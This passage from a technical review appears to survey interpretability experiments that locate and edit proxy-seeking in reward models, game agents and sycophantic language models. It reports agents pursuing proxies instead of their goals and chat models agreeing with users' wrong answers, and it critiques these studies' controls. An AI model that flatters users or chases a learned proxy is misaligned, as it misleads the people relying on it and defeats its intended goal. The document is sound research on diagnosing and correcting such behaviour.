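Patching could test whether the 597 significant heads cause the model's answers to change with the rewards. One would run the prompt in which every reward is 1, patch in those heads' outputs from the prompt with random rewards, and see whether the next answer changes as it does under the random rewards. Patching 597 randomly chosen heads from the same layers would be the control. Song and colleagues report no such intervention. Even a positive result would concern rewards that the model reads in its prompt, not a preference for a proxy that training has built into its weights.

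### Removing part of the input

Researchers can also remove part of the input instead of part of the network. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama-3.1-8B reward model on HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sahoo and Junkin used. They tested how often the model scored the human-preferred response above the rejected one as they removed more of the preceding conversation.

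| Share of the conversation removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model still kept 84% of its advantage over guessing after 90% of the conversation was removed. Dou and colleagues conclude that it learned a shortcut and largely ignores what the user said when judging responses. If so, the model is relying on a proxy, because a response that sounds good on its own can be a bad answer to the question.

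The result is weaker than it looks because they removed text from the beginning. They also found that the text that matters for judging a response tends to be near the end of the conversation. The user's latest request is usually there, so the last 10% may often include most of it. The sharper fall between 90% and 97% fits this explanation. Removing the same amount of text from the end, or from random places, would help distinguish a model that ignores the conversation from one that needs only the last message.

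A model may also use information that it could do without. If one of two responses insults the user, it is probably the worse one whatever the conversation was about, so a model could rank the pair correctly with or without the context. This resembles the circuit in which either head suffices, because the response and the conversation can both lead to the same ranking.

A more direct test is to change the conversation so that a good response becomes a bad one. Dou and colleagues did this by hand in a few cases, and the rewards stayed high. In one, the score rose from 2.87 to 2.95 when it should have dropped. A larger set of such edits would measure the reliance properly but wouldn't locate its cause. The model might fail to move information from the relevant words to the last token, or it might move that information and then give it no weight.

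### Probes

From the activations at a chosen layer and position, a probe predicts a label, such as whether the prompt contains a visible test. A linear probe calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u \cdot h + c)}},$$

where $h$ is the activation vector and $\hat p$ is the estimated probability of the label. Training adjusts the vector $u$ and the constant $c$ to fit labelled examples. The model itself stays the same.

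High accuracy on new examples proves that a linear classifier can extract the information from those activations. The accuracy has to be compared with a baseline, because if a model hacks on 2% of its attempts, a probe that always predicts "no hack" is 98% accurate. Accuracy on the training examples proves very little, because a linear probe on a vector with 4,096 entries can usually fit any labels if it has fewer than 4,096 examples. Shuffling the labels and training again shows how much of the accuracy comes from such fitting.

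A probe can accurately detect information that the model does not use. Suppose an activation vector has two entries. One is 1 if the prompt contains a visible test, and the other is 1 if the specification asks for a loop. If the later layers do not use the first entry, a probe can still detect the test with 100% accuracy, but that entry has no effect on the program the model writes. Similarly, a probe for exploit reasoning can be a useful monitor without identifying what causes the exploit.

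Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to location. What a component adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later component cancels it, so a fact written in layer 2 may still be readable in layer 30. High accuracy across all the layers in between doesn't mean each of them is involved. A failed probe doesn't prove the information is missing, either, because the model may have stored it at another position or in a form that a linear classifier can't extract. For example, no linear probe can detect from two binary entries whether exactly one of them is 1.

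To find out whether the model uses what a probe detects, researchers have to change the activations. If $u$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, replacing the activation vector $h$ with $h - (u \cdot h)\,u$ removes its component along that direction. Researchers then measure the behaviour, using the removal of a random direction as a control. Beigi, Jin and Huang's experiment on hacking followed this pattern. Barez and colleagues recommend such intervention tests for probes, as well as a search for confounding features that correlate with the label.

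However, an intervention is informative only if the model still has something to compute after it. Nadaf derived directions for six concepts by averaging the difference in activations between contrasting examples, then added each direction to Skywork's activations and measured the change in the score. The score rose linearly for every concept, which Nadaf interprets as causal evidence. But the library Nadaf used intervenes at the last layer by default. Adding $\alpha v$ there changes the score $w \cdot h_{\text{final}}$ by $\alpha\, w \cdot v$, which is linear in $\alpha$ for any direction $v$, including a random one.

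The reported numbers fit this explanation. If the slope is $w \cdot v$, dividing it by the cosine between the two vectors should give the length of $w$ for every concept. The six results all lie between 2.8 and 3.0, so the experiment seems to have measured the same geometric relationship twice. Adding the directions at a middle layer would be a real test, because the remaining layers would then determine whether the directions affect the output.

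The directions also may not represent the concepts they are named after. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet both directions raised the score by similar amounts. They may share some other feature of the examples, such as length. The agreement direction raised the score most, although in a separate test with two pairs Skywork scored honest corrections much higher than flattering agreement. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. The direction may instead mostly represent something other than agreement. Extracting it again from examples matched for length and quality would help test this.

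## Small agents whose reward and proxy are both known

It is hard to tell whether a patching result is right in a large reward model, because nobody knows in advance which components produce the model's score. Small agents in games are easier to check because researchers write the reward and choose which other feature accompanies it during training. They can then separate the two and see which one the agent pursues before and after an edit.

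### Agents that learned a correlate of the reward

Langosco and colleagues built several games in which the reward and the proxy are both known. In CoinRun, the agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. When they placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. This remedy only helps developers who already know about the proxy.

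The exact proxy was harder to identify. The training method uses a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which chooses the moves. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and the highest to those beside the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. The actor and critic had trained on the same episodes, but the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall.

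In another game, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version and concluded that the agents detect the goal through a specific colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel is arbitrary. For example, an agent that looked for high values in the green channel would detect a yellow gem and miss a red line. It would choose the gem without having a general preference for colour, so a researcher who searched its network for one would not find it.

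The agent's internal state may also give little warning of mistakes. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help. This improved the agents' performance, but those that used their internal state to decide when to ask for help asked only after they had made mistakes.

### A maze network without attention

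Langosco and colleagues also trained a network to steer a mouse through a maze to cheese that was always in the top-right region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines this network, which has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which apply small filters across an image. The network has no attention, so studying it can't test whether attention carries proxy reliance, but the paper shows how a network can store a known goal and what happens when someone edits that goal.

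A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations. In 11 of these channels, the active positions follow the cheese. Mini and colleagues tested these channels by patching in activations from other mazes and checking the most likely move at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. That move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

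They then set one of the 32,768 activations to a large positive value, and the mouse often headed for the corresponding part of the maze. They measured this by the geometric mean of the probability, at each step, of following the direct path to the target. Over all targets in 13×13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow a ten-step path exactly only 1.3% of the time, although it might still arrive by a detour. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

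The cheese is the intended goal, however, and the corner is the proxy. Mini and colleagues also computed a cheese vector, the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze, and a similar vector for the corner. Subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, and adding the corner vector made it more likely to go to the corner. Both edits would make the misgeneralisation worse. The opposite edits might have corrected it, but adding the cheese vector had no effect on cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner.

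One possible explanation is that the cheese vector encodes the presence of cheese instead of the strength of the preference for it. Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding it when cheese is visible would then give the network information it already has.

A follow-up project on the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, came closer to correcting it. In the last convolutional layer, high activity in channel 121 makes the mouse go up. When this channel was very active in mazes like the training ones, going up led to the cheese 99.5% of the time. In other mazes it led to the cheese only 39% of the time, but the mouse still went up in 95% of them. Setting the channel to zero increased the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52% over 1,000 mazes.

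All of those mazes had the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful. The edit is a useful causal test but a poor general correction, because it weakens a habit of going up and would presumably do harm if the cheese were above the mouse. Zeroing 16 important channels changed many moves, but the mouse still went to the cheese, which suggests that the network distributes the information widely.

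### A one-layer Decision Transformer

A Decision Transformer learns to imitate recorded episodes, including bad ones. At each step, it receives a label called the reward-to-go, which is the total reward that the recorded agent earned from that step to the end of the episode:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k.$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $T$ is the last step. After training, the user chooses the label, setting it high to make the model act as agents did in successful episodes or low to make it act as they did in failures.

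Joseph Bloom's *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023) analysed a very small decision transformer that moves around a grid. Reaching a green goal square earns a positive reward, and hitting a wall or a moving obstacle earns −1. The model has two attention heads and one MLP, and its only inputs are the reward-to-go and its current view. It computes the next action at the position that holds the view, so the reward-to-go can affect the action only through attention.

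With a reward-to-go of −1, the model stays off the goal. With 0.9, it avoids obstacles and heads for the goal. Bloom replaced each component's output with an average in situations where the model otherwise had almost no chance of moving forward:

| Component ablated | Reward-to-go | Square ahead | Probability of moving forward after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | −1 | Goal, approached from the top | 0.48 |
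| Head 1 | 0.9 | Obstacle | 0.90 |
| MLP | −1 | Goal, approached from the left | 0.88 |

Even in a model with three components, the location of a behaviour depends on the situation. Staying off the goal requires head 0 when the model approaches from the top and the MLP when it approaches from the left. Masking the reward-to-go from the heads would affect both cases, but it would also stop the model from following any target.

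Some behaviour needs neither component. When a wall is directly ahead, the embedding of that square alone lowers the score for moving forward by about 3.2 relative to turning right. Bloom removed the normalisation steps from the model, so contributions like this one add up exactly, unlike those in Nadaf's reward models. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* found a feature for the agent's instruction in the observation embedding of a later Decision Transformer and confirmed its effect by intervening on it directly.

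Bloom's model also had an accidental proxy. The game represents an obstacle by the number 6 and the goal by 8, and head 1 makes the model less likely to move forward when the number ahead is high. Early versions of the model avoided the goal as well as the obstacles, until Bloom gave the final steps of episodes more weight in training.

The probabilities in the table come from individual situations, and Bloom describes the analysis as a proof of concept. The edits also damaged competence, since the model walks into obstacles without head 1. A more important limitation, shared with Song and colleagues' experiment, is that the reward-to-go is part of the input, so the ablations concern a stated target rather than a learned proxy.

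### Changing the goals of a Gated Transformer-XL agent

In 2025, a researcher tried to redirect a larger agent, a Gated Transformer-XL with about 5 million weights. This architecture reads a buffer of past observations and uses learned gates instead of plain additions to the residual stream. The agent played Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and earned rewards for achievements such as gathering materials and crafting tools.

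The researcher trained linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but probes trained on the raw observations did just as well. If an agent has no wood and is standing beside a tree, its next item is easy to guess from the observation alone. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

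Changing the weights worked much better. The researcher trained copies of the agent with rewards for new tasks, such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water, while penalising changes to the weights. The researcher then transplanted only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting 500 to 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough to make it perform as well on the new task as the retrained copy. This comparison used the average return over 1,000 episodes, so it doesn't show the share of episodes in which the agent changed its goal.

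Many of the transplanted weights were also among those that changed most when the researcher repeated the training with different random seeds. Hunting zombies and hunting skeletons also affected many of the same weights. Transplanting the weights for two goals usually made the agent pursue both.

This is good evidence that a small edit can redirect the agent, but weaker evidence that its goal occupies a small part of the network. Penalising changes favours solutions that change few weights, so the penalty may have produced some of the apparent localisation. A small change could also override the old behaviour without touching the weights that produce it. The analysis ranked weights by how much they changed and did not separate attention from the MLPs, so it does not show whether the changes were mainly in attention.

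The researcher found no general setting that could be changed to give the agent any chosen goal. Each goal had its own set of weights, and the agent's behaviour looked more like reflexes than long-term planning. The reported returns were for the new rewards, so it's unclear how much of the original behaviour survived.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 96 convolutional maze agents to reach one coloured shape and then retrained them to reach another. After the second stage, the agents still preferred features of the first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. But the mazes in the second stage contained only the new goal, so training never penalised the old preference. Correcting a known proxy would instead involve showing the agent the old cue and withholding the reward.

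### Larger agents and the limits of the comparison

Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, studied VPT, a 250-million-parameter Minecraft agent that combines a convolutional network with four attention layers. When a villager in brown clothes stands still under tree leaves, the agent mistakes the villager for a tree and punches it to death in about 30% of episodes. Ablating a single attention output changed the agent's actions only when the agent was already uncertain.

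Softmax may explain part of this result. Suppose a component adds 3 to the score for attacking, relative to the alternative. Removing it would lower a 99.99% probability of attacking only to 99.8%, but would lower a 50% probability to about 5%. An experimenter looking for the heads behind a confident mistake should therefore compare the scores before softmax.

In a much larger transformer, the effect of an edit depended on the layer where it was made. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, studied OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot. All ten tasks take place in the same scene, so only the written instruction determines the goal. They patched in activations from a different instruction and measured how much of the difference between the robot's first actions under the two instructions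 this reproduced. At layer 8, patching the instruction tokens reproduced 94% of the difference and patching the last prompt token reproduced 4%. From layer 16 onward, the figures were 18% and 77%.

Adding a fixed vector at the instruction tokens in layer 8 made the robot complete the other task in 12 of 18 runs. Fixed vectors and one-off patches at layers 12 to 20 redirected none of 158 runs. Each robot action consists of several tokens, and after a one-off patch the later tokens could still attend to the unedited instruction. Patching every action token at layer 24 redirected 15 of 18 runs.

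A probe can also detect information in OpenVLA that the model does not use. A linear classifier detected the word "not" with perfect accuracy at layer 4, but when the instruction forbade a task, the robot still carried it out in 79% of runs.

| Agent | Was the goal in one place? | Was it in attention? | Competence after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze network | No, at least 11 channels follow the cheese | The network has no attention | The mouse could still navigate, but not to every target |
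| Decision Transformer | No, its location depended on the situation | Partly | Removing head 1 caused collisions |
| Gated Transformer-XL | Unclear, though a small weight change could redirect it | Not tested separately | Good on new tasks, unclear on the original ones |
| OpenVLA | It moved between token positions | Attention moved it, and edits to the residual stream could change it | The robot completed the other task in 12 of 18 runs |

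The OpenVLA result probably carries over to language models, because they also generate output one token at a time while attending to the prompt. If an experimenter removes a user's opinion from the activations at the last prompt token, the model may recover it from earlier in the prompt when generating later tokens. The asymmetry in the maze network is a reason to test an edit in the direction that would correct the behaviour, since being able to strengthen a proxy does not guarantee being able to weaken it.

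Other results may depend on how simple the tasks are. The proxy in the maze is a fixed corner, and the Decision Transformer has so few components that Bloom could ablate each one separately. A chat model could infer what will please a user from a stated opinion, a claim of expertise or the tone of a question, and it may process each cue differently. The failure to find a separate goal representation in the Craftax agent may also not generalise to language models, because they learn from text that describes many different goals and may represent them more explicitly.

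## Masking attention heads

A stated opinion is the easiest of these cues to study, because an experimenter can add it to a prompt or remove it without changing anything else. It also occupies known token positions, and only attention can move information from those positions to the ones where the model generates its answer. Researchers have therefore searched chat models for the heads that carry the opinion and tested how the models behave when those heads are masked.

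### Zeroing, averaging, patching and knockout

In symbols, a head's output at position $i$ is

$$o_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij} v_j,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is its attention weight on position $j$, $v_j$ is the value vector there, and $W_O$ is a learned matrix. Zero ablation, mean ablation and patching all replace $o_i$ itself. Knockout masks chosen positions by changing the weights $a_{ij}$ instead. The experimenter adds a very large negative number, such as $-10^9$, to the scores of those positions before the softmax, which makes their weights practically zero.

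Suppose a head attends to three tokens: the letter of the answer that the user prefers, a word from the question, and a line break. Their attention scores are 1.79, 1.10 and 0, which give weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For simplicity, let each token's value be a single number, the amount by which it raises the score of the user's answer. These values are 5, −1 and 1, so the head's output is 0.6 × 5 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 2.8. Knocking out the first token raises the other weights to 0.75 and 0.25, and the output becomes −0.5. The head now slightly lowers the score of the user's answer, because the weight on the word from the question has more than doubled.

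For patching, suppose the first token has a score and a value of 0 in a prompt without the opinion. The attention weights are then 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the head's output is −0.4.

| Edit | Head's output |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 |
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation, averaging the prompts with and without the opinion | 1.2 |
| Patching from the prompt without the opinion | −0.4 |
| Knockout of the opinion | −0.5 |

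Patching and knockout give nearly the same result because both remove the opinion from what the head reads. Zeroing also removes what the head read from the other two tokens. Mean ablation leaves over 40% of the effect in place because half of the prompts used to compute the average contained the opinion.

The edits also differ in what a developer needs to apply them. Zero and mean ablation require only the head's location, but knockout also requires the positions of the cue. Patching requires a second prompt without the cue, and a developer who has that prompt could use the model's answer to it instead, so patching is mainly a way to find heads.

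Knockout can fail to block information if it covers too few positions. If the experimenter blocks attention only from the last token to the opinion, information about the opinion can still reach the last token through a word in between that attended to the opinion in an earlier layer. Zeroing a head also differs from turning it down in more than strength. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), partial scaling had weak and inconsistent effects on a model's compliance with jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat its safety training), even for heads whose removal mattered.

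### Heads that carry a stated opinion

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice science questions in two versions. The plain prompt contains only the question and its four options. The deceptive prompt adds a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". Both prompts end partway through the model's reply, so that the next token is the letter of its answer.

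The experiments start from questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt contains no opinion, even after the letters or contents of the options are swapped. On 32.8% of these questions, at least one of the three possible wrong opinions changes the model's answer. The experiments keep only those questions and pair each with its most effective wrong opinion. Before any edit, the model therefore answers 100% of the plain prompts correctly and agrees with the user on 100% of the deceptive ones.

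A head that restores the correct answer when patched might carry the opinion, or it might just retrieve whichever answer the model has selected. Chen and colleagues separated these possibilities with a third prompt that contains no opinion but swaps the letters of the correct option and a wrong one, for example changing the correct letter from D to B. The head should matter in this prompt too if it retrieves answers, but not if it carries the opinion.

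Chen and colleagues first patched the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. When the letters were swapped, patching had almost no effect before layer 17. When there was an opinion, the effect began around layer 12, so the opinion reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer. They then patched single heads. From layer 17 onward, mostly the same heads mattered in both cases, and the correlation between their effects in the two cases was 0.85. In earlier layers the correlation was only 0.26, and some heads mattered only when there was an opinion. They call these opinion heads.

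Patching the four strongest opinion heads, out of the model's 1,024 heads, reduced the sycophancy rate from 100% to 13.5% on questions the model had answered sycophantically. If the patch caused no new sycophancy on the other questions, the rate over all the questions the model knew would fall from 32.8% to about 4.4%. Some of the answers not counted as sycophantic could still be wrong, because the rate counts only answers that match the user's.

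Zero ablation is closer to an edit that a developer could use. Zeroing a single opinion head raised accuracy on the deceptive prompts by up to 44 percentage points, and no single head cost more than 6 points on the plain ones. The opinion was less concentrated in two other models:

| Model | Heads patched | Sycophancy rate after patching | Largest gain from zeroing one head | Largest loss on plain prompts |
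|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 13.5% | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 18.6% | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10 | 23.0% | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

These results look like edit A in the earlier invented example, and they are good evidence that masking a few heads can reduce this kind of sycophancy. The control is weaker than it should be. Chen and colleagues measured the patching effect of every head and found that most had little effect, but they do not report zeroing random groups of heads. They also seem to have ranked the heads and measured the ablations on the same questions, which would exaggerate the effect of the chosen heads.

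The results are much weaker evidence that attention matters more than MLPs. Some heads had to carry the opinion to the last token, so the informative finding is that four were nearly enough in Llama. Chen and colleagues did not patch MLPs, and MLPs may well help turn the opinion into a wrong answer.

The opinion heads seem to respond to the user's opinion rather than to a particular wording. Eight of the ten strongest were the same when the model answered trivia questions without lettered options, when the opinion came in a second turn, and when the user described an answer without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". Transferring an opinion head's output to an unrelated question pushed the model only slightly toward the first question's wrong answer, about a fifth as much as transferring the output of a head that retrieves answers.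 Chen and colleagues conclude that the opinion heads mostly indicate which answer the user prefers, and that later heads look up the answer.

However, only four of the ten matched when the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer. Several of the heads that mattered only in this case encoded the model's original answer, apparently to suppress it. Llama gave in to such pushback on 38.6% of questions, slightly more often than it accepted a stated opinion. Masking only the opinion heads could easily leave much of this behaviour in place.

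### Heads for different kinds of sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for separate mechanisms behind different motives for agreeing. They told Gemma-2-9B-it to play a person who agrees to preserve warmth, one who flatters to win approval, one who yields to avoid conflict, or a neutral person. The model responded to the same 948 situations in each role. They then zeroed attention heads one at a time and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

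The 96 heads tested all came from six of the model's 42 layers. For 26 of them, masking the head disrupted the warm character's output over 1.5 times as much as it disrupted the other two characters' output on average. No head was selective for the flatterer or the conflict-avoider.

The warm character's next token may be easier to disturb, which would explain the imbalance more simply than heads dedicated to warmth. Many heads would then appear selective for that character and none for the others. Jain and colleagues list separate results for six heads in layer 22, and all six had their largest effect on the warm character. Dividing each head's effect by the average head's effect on the same character would test this explanation.

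KL divergence also doesn't show whether masking a head makes the model more or less agreeable. Heads with opposite effects can score the same, so these scores cannot establish whether masking any of them reduces sycophancy. The prompts also tell the model to be sycophantic, so the heads that matter may be those involved in following a role, whether or not they contribute to the agreement that a model learned from approval.

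Zero ablation of head 10 in layer 22 disrupted the output about ten times as much as mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average. The head's constant output seems to matter far more than how it varies from prompt to prompt, because mean ablation had a small effect, which means the average replaced nearly everything the head contributed. Jain and colleagues appear to interpret the comparison backwards. They take a high ratio of the first effect to the second as a sign that the head carries information specific to a character, which the average cannot replace.

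In the study, head 12 in layer 26 changed its attention pattern more than any other head when the model played a sycophantic character, yet removing it made almost no difference to the output. Head 7 in layer 30 had a clear effect on the output despite its unremarkable attention pattern. Choosing which head to mask by how much its attention changed would therefore have selected head 12 instead of head 7.

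### Backups, chains and heads that cancel

Jain and colleagues also zeroed their six highest-priority heads together, which had only 17% to 24% of the summed effect of zeroing each head separately. They conclude that the heads are backups that compensate for one another's loss.

Backup heads should make the joint effect larger than the sum of the individual effects, as in the earlier toy circuit where either head suffices. A joint effect below the sum is more typical of heads that all have to work, such as heads in series, where each passes information to the next. Six equally important heads in a single chain would have a joint effect of one sixth of the sum, or 17%, because removing one already breaks the chain. Jain and colleagues measured a ratio close to this.

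The results for pairs rule out a simple chain, at least for some of these heads. Removing heads 10 and 11 in layer 22 together had 24% of the sum of their separate effects, but heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot pass information to each other. Head 5 in layer 18 could pass information to head 3 in layer 22. If it acted only through that head, removing both would have the same effect as removing the later one alone. Calculated from the published sums, the separate effects were about 0.008 for the later head and 0.007 for the earlier one, but removing both had an effect of only 0.002.

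If the joint effect of removing two heads is less than half the sum of their individual effects, removing both disrupts the output less than removing only the more important one. This suggests that the heads partly cancel. For example, if one head adds 2 to a token's score and another subtracts 1.5, removing the first changes the score by 2 and removing the second changes it by 1.5, but removing both changes it by only 0.5.

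Using KL divergence makes the sums harder to interpret because, for small edits, it grows with roughly the square of the change in the scores. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the same token's score and do not interact. Removing both changes the score twice as much as removing one, which roughly quadruples the KL divergence, so the joint effect is about twice the sum of the individual effects. Jain and colleagues describe three pairs of heads as synergistic, with joint effects of 1.4 to 1.7 times the sum, but heads that do not interact could produce those ratios.

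The result for six heads also doesn't extend to larger groups. The joint effect of the ten highest-priority heads was between 0.96 and 1.48 times the sum of their individual effects, depending on the character, but at most 4.4% of the effect of removing a full layer. Chen and colleagues got much larger effects in the same Gemma model by patching ten heads. One likely reason is that their cue is a short opinion that has to reach the last token, whereas a description of a character can influence the processing of every token that follows it.

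### Whether a head is the right unit

Even if masking a head reduces sycophancy, the head may also have other functions. When choosing which heads to zero first, Chen and colleagues therefore favoured those whose removal restored correct answers without lowering plain accuracy, even if other heads carried more of the opinion. They did not base this order on the patching effects.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, divided heads into smaller parts. Leaving constants aside, one can rewrite a head's output as

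$$o = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (\bar{x} \cdot u_k)\, v_k,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the attention-weighted average of the residual-stream vectors that the head reads. Each term measures how far that average points along one direction, $u_k$, and writes the result along another, $v_k$. The number $\sigma_k$ sets the term's strength. The decomposition, called singular value decomposition, makes the reading directions perpendicular to one another, and likewise the writing directions. Ahmad and colleagues applied it to the matrices that determine attention scores and to the MLPs too, then trained a mask to keep as few directions as possible without changing the output of GPT-2 small, an early language model.

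One of the tasks uses sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. About 9% of the directions were enough to reproduce the model's choice on 77% of examples, though accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70. Directions within one important head, head 6 in layer 9, seemed to have different functions. One separated names from words for actions, another responded strongly to names, and a third responded almost exclusively to the first token of the text.

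If opinion heads also combine several functions, zeroing one may remove unrelated functions along with the opinion signal, and masking a single direction could do less damage. But Ahmad and colleagues inferred each direction's function from the tokens that activated it, and did not test each direction's effect separately. They also derived the directions from the weights alone, so a function such as carrying an opinion may not line up with any one of them.

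A single head can also be too small a unit. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) used probes to find information about sycophancy in a small subset of the middle-layer heads of a Gemma-3 model, but the model may also use other heads. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026), mean ablation of a chosen set of heads affected a 7-billion-parameter model but not a 70-billion-parameter one, which Pandey attributes to redundancy in the larger model. Patching the same set did have a strong effect in the larger model, as one would expect if other heads served as backups.

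### Proxy heads or general heads

The most important question for correction is whether opinion heads exist because training rewarded approval or are general heads for using what the user said. Chen and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its base model. They found seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest answer-retrieval heads in both models. Learning to predict text was apparently enough to produce most of the mechanism.

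Later training strengthened the effect of the early heads. The ten strongest early heads in the instruction-tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The averages for answer-retrieval heads were almost identical, at 0.118 and 0.117. Choosing heads for their strength in the tuned model exaggerates the increase, but comparing the spread of effects in the two models avoids this bias and leads to a similar conclusion. The ratio of the spreads, calculated by dividing the reported regression slope by the correlation, is about 1.96 for early heads and 1.05 for late ones.

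This fits the idea that rewarding approval amplifies an existing mechanism, much as it amplifies an existing rate of agreement in Shapira and colleagues' formula. But instruction tuning could also explain the result, because it teaches a model to follow requests, which requires paying more attention to what users say.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, come closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning. The Qwen3 models they studied can answer with or without first writing out their reasoning, and an empty reasoning section in the prompt selects the mode without reasoning. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded correct answers in that mode, the models drifted back towards reasoning. To locate the change, they ran the original model on fixed text and replaced one head's output with that of the same head in the trained model.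 In the 8-billion-parameter model, replacing one head's output reproduced 44% of the shift in activations towards the reasoning mode. That head was also one of those that attended most to the empty reasoning section.

So reinforcement learning can change behaviour largely through what existing heads transmit. Those heads' own weights need not have changed, because a head's output also depends on what earlier layers write to the residual stream. Zhu and colleagues did not patch MLPs for comparison. The model was rewarded for correct answers, so the experiment doesn't locate reliance on a proxy. Their knockout experiments used only the original model, so they give no evidence about where the learned change is.

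Different ways of searching for "sycophancy heads" can find heads with opposite roles. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion, while Pandey compared wrong opinions with correct ones and selected heads that also distinguish false statements from true ones. Zeroing 13 such heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements hardly changed. These heads seem to carry a signal that the user is wrong, so masking them removes a basis for disagreeing. Such heads also persist when sycophancy declines. Meta's updated training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model cut sycophancy tenfold, but 51 of the 72 most important heads for sycophancy were still among the most important for judging false statements, down from 57.

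If opinion heads are general, masking them will also stop the model from benefiting when the user is right. Suppose users state an answer to 100 questions and are correct on 70. A model that always agrees gets 70 right. If the model would get 60 right without seeing the opinions, a mask that makes it ignore them lowers its score from 70 to 60. On a test that includes only the 30 wrong opinions, the same mask might raise accuracy from 0% to 60%.

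Chen and colleagues measured accuracy when the user gave no opinion or a wrong one, but not when the user gave a correct one. They also leave open whether the same heads carry information about users' preferences in longer conversations, where a model may need to use earlier details such as a nut allergy or a request for code in Python. Testing both would show how much useful information the mask removes along with the sycophancy.

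## Reweighting and steering attention

Some edits change an attention head's influence without removing the head. They could reduce sycophancy with less loss of accuracy than masking, but they could also leave enough of the signal in place for the model to keep agreeing with users.

### Three operations and a worked case

The simplest of these edits multiplies a head's output by a factor:

$$o_h' = \gamma\, o_h, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

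All of the head's contributions shrink in the same proportion, whichever tokens they came from.

An attention bias is more selective. The experimenter adds a number $b$ to the scores of chosen tokens before the softmax. Knockout is the extreme case. As *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) explains, the bias multiplies the chosen tokens' terms in the softmax by $e^b$ and leaves the other terms alone. If the chosen tokens had a share $s$ of the head's attention, their new share follows from a formula given by He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*:

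$$s' = \frac{e^b s}{1 + (e^b - 1)\,s}.$$

Head steering adds a fixed vector to the output of selected heads:

$$z_h' = z_h + \alpha\,\sigma\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

Here $z_h$ is the weighted average of the value vectors, before the head multiplies it by $W_O$. The direction $w$ comes from a probe, $\sigma$ is presumably the usual spread of the activations along $w$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the head's output away from the behaviour that the probe detects.

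The head in the earlier example gives a weight of 0.6 to the user's preferred answer, 0.3 to a word from the question and 0.1 to a line break. Adding −2 to the score for the user's answer multiplies its softmax term by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135. The three terms are then 0.081, 0.3 and 0.1, and dividing them by their sum gives weights of 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21. The weight on the user's answer falls by 72%.

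| Edit | Weight on the user's answer | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 2.8 |
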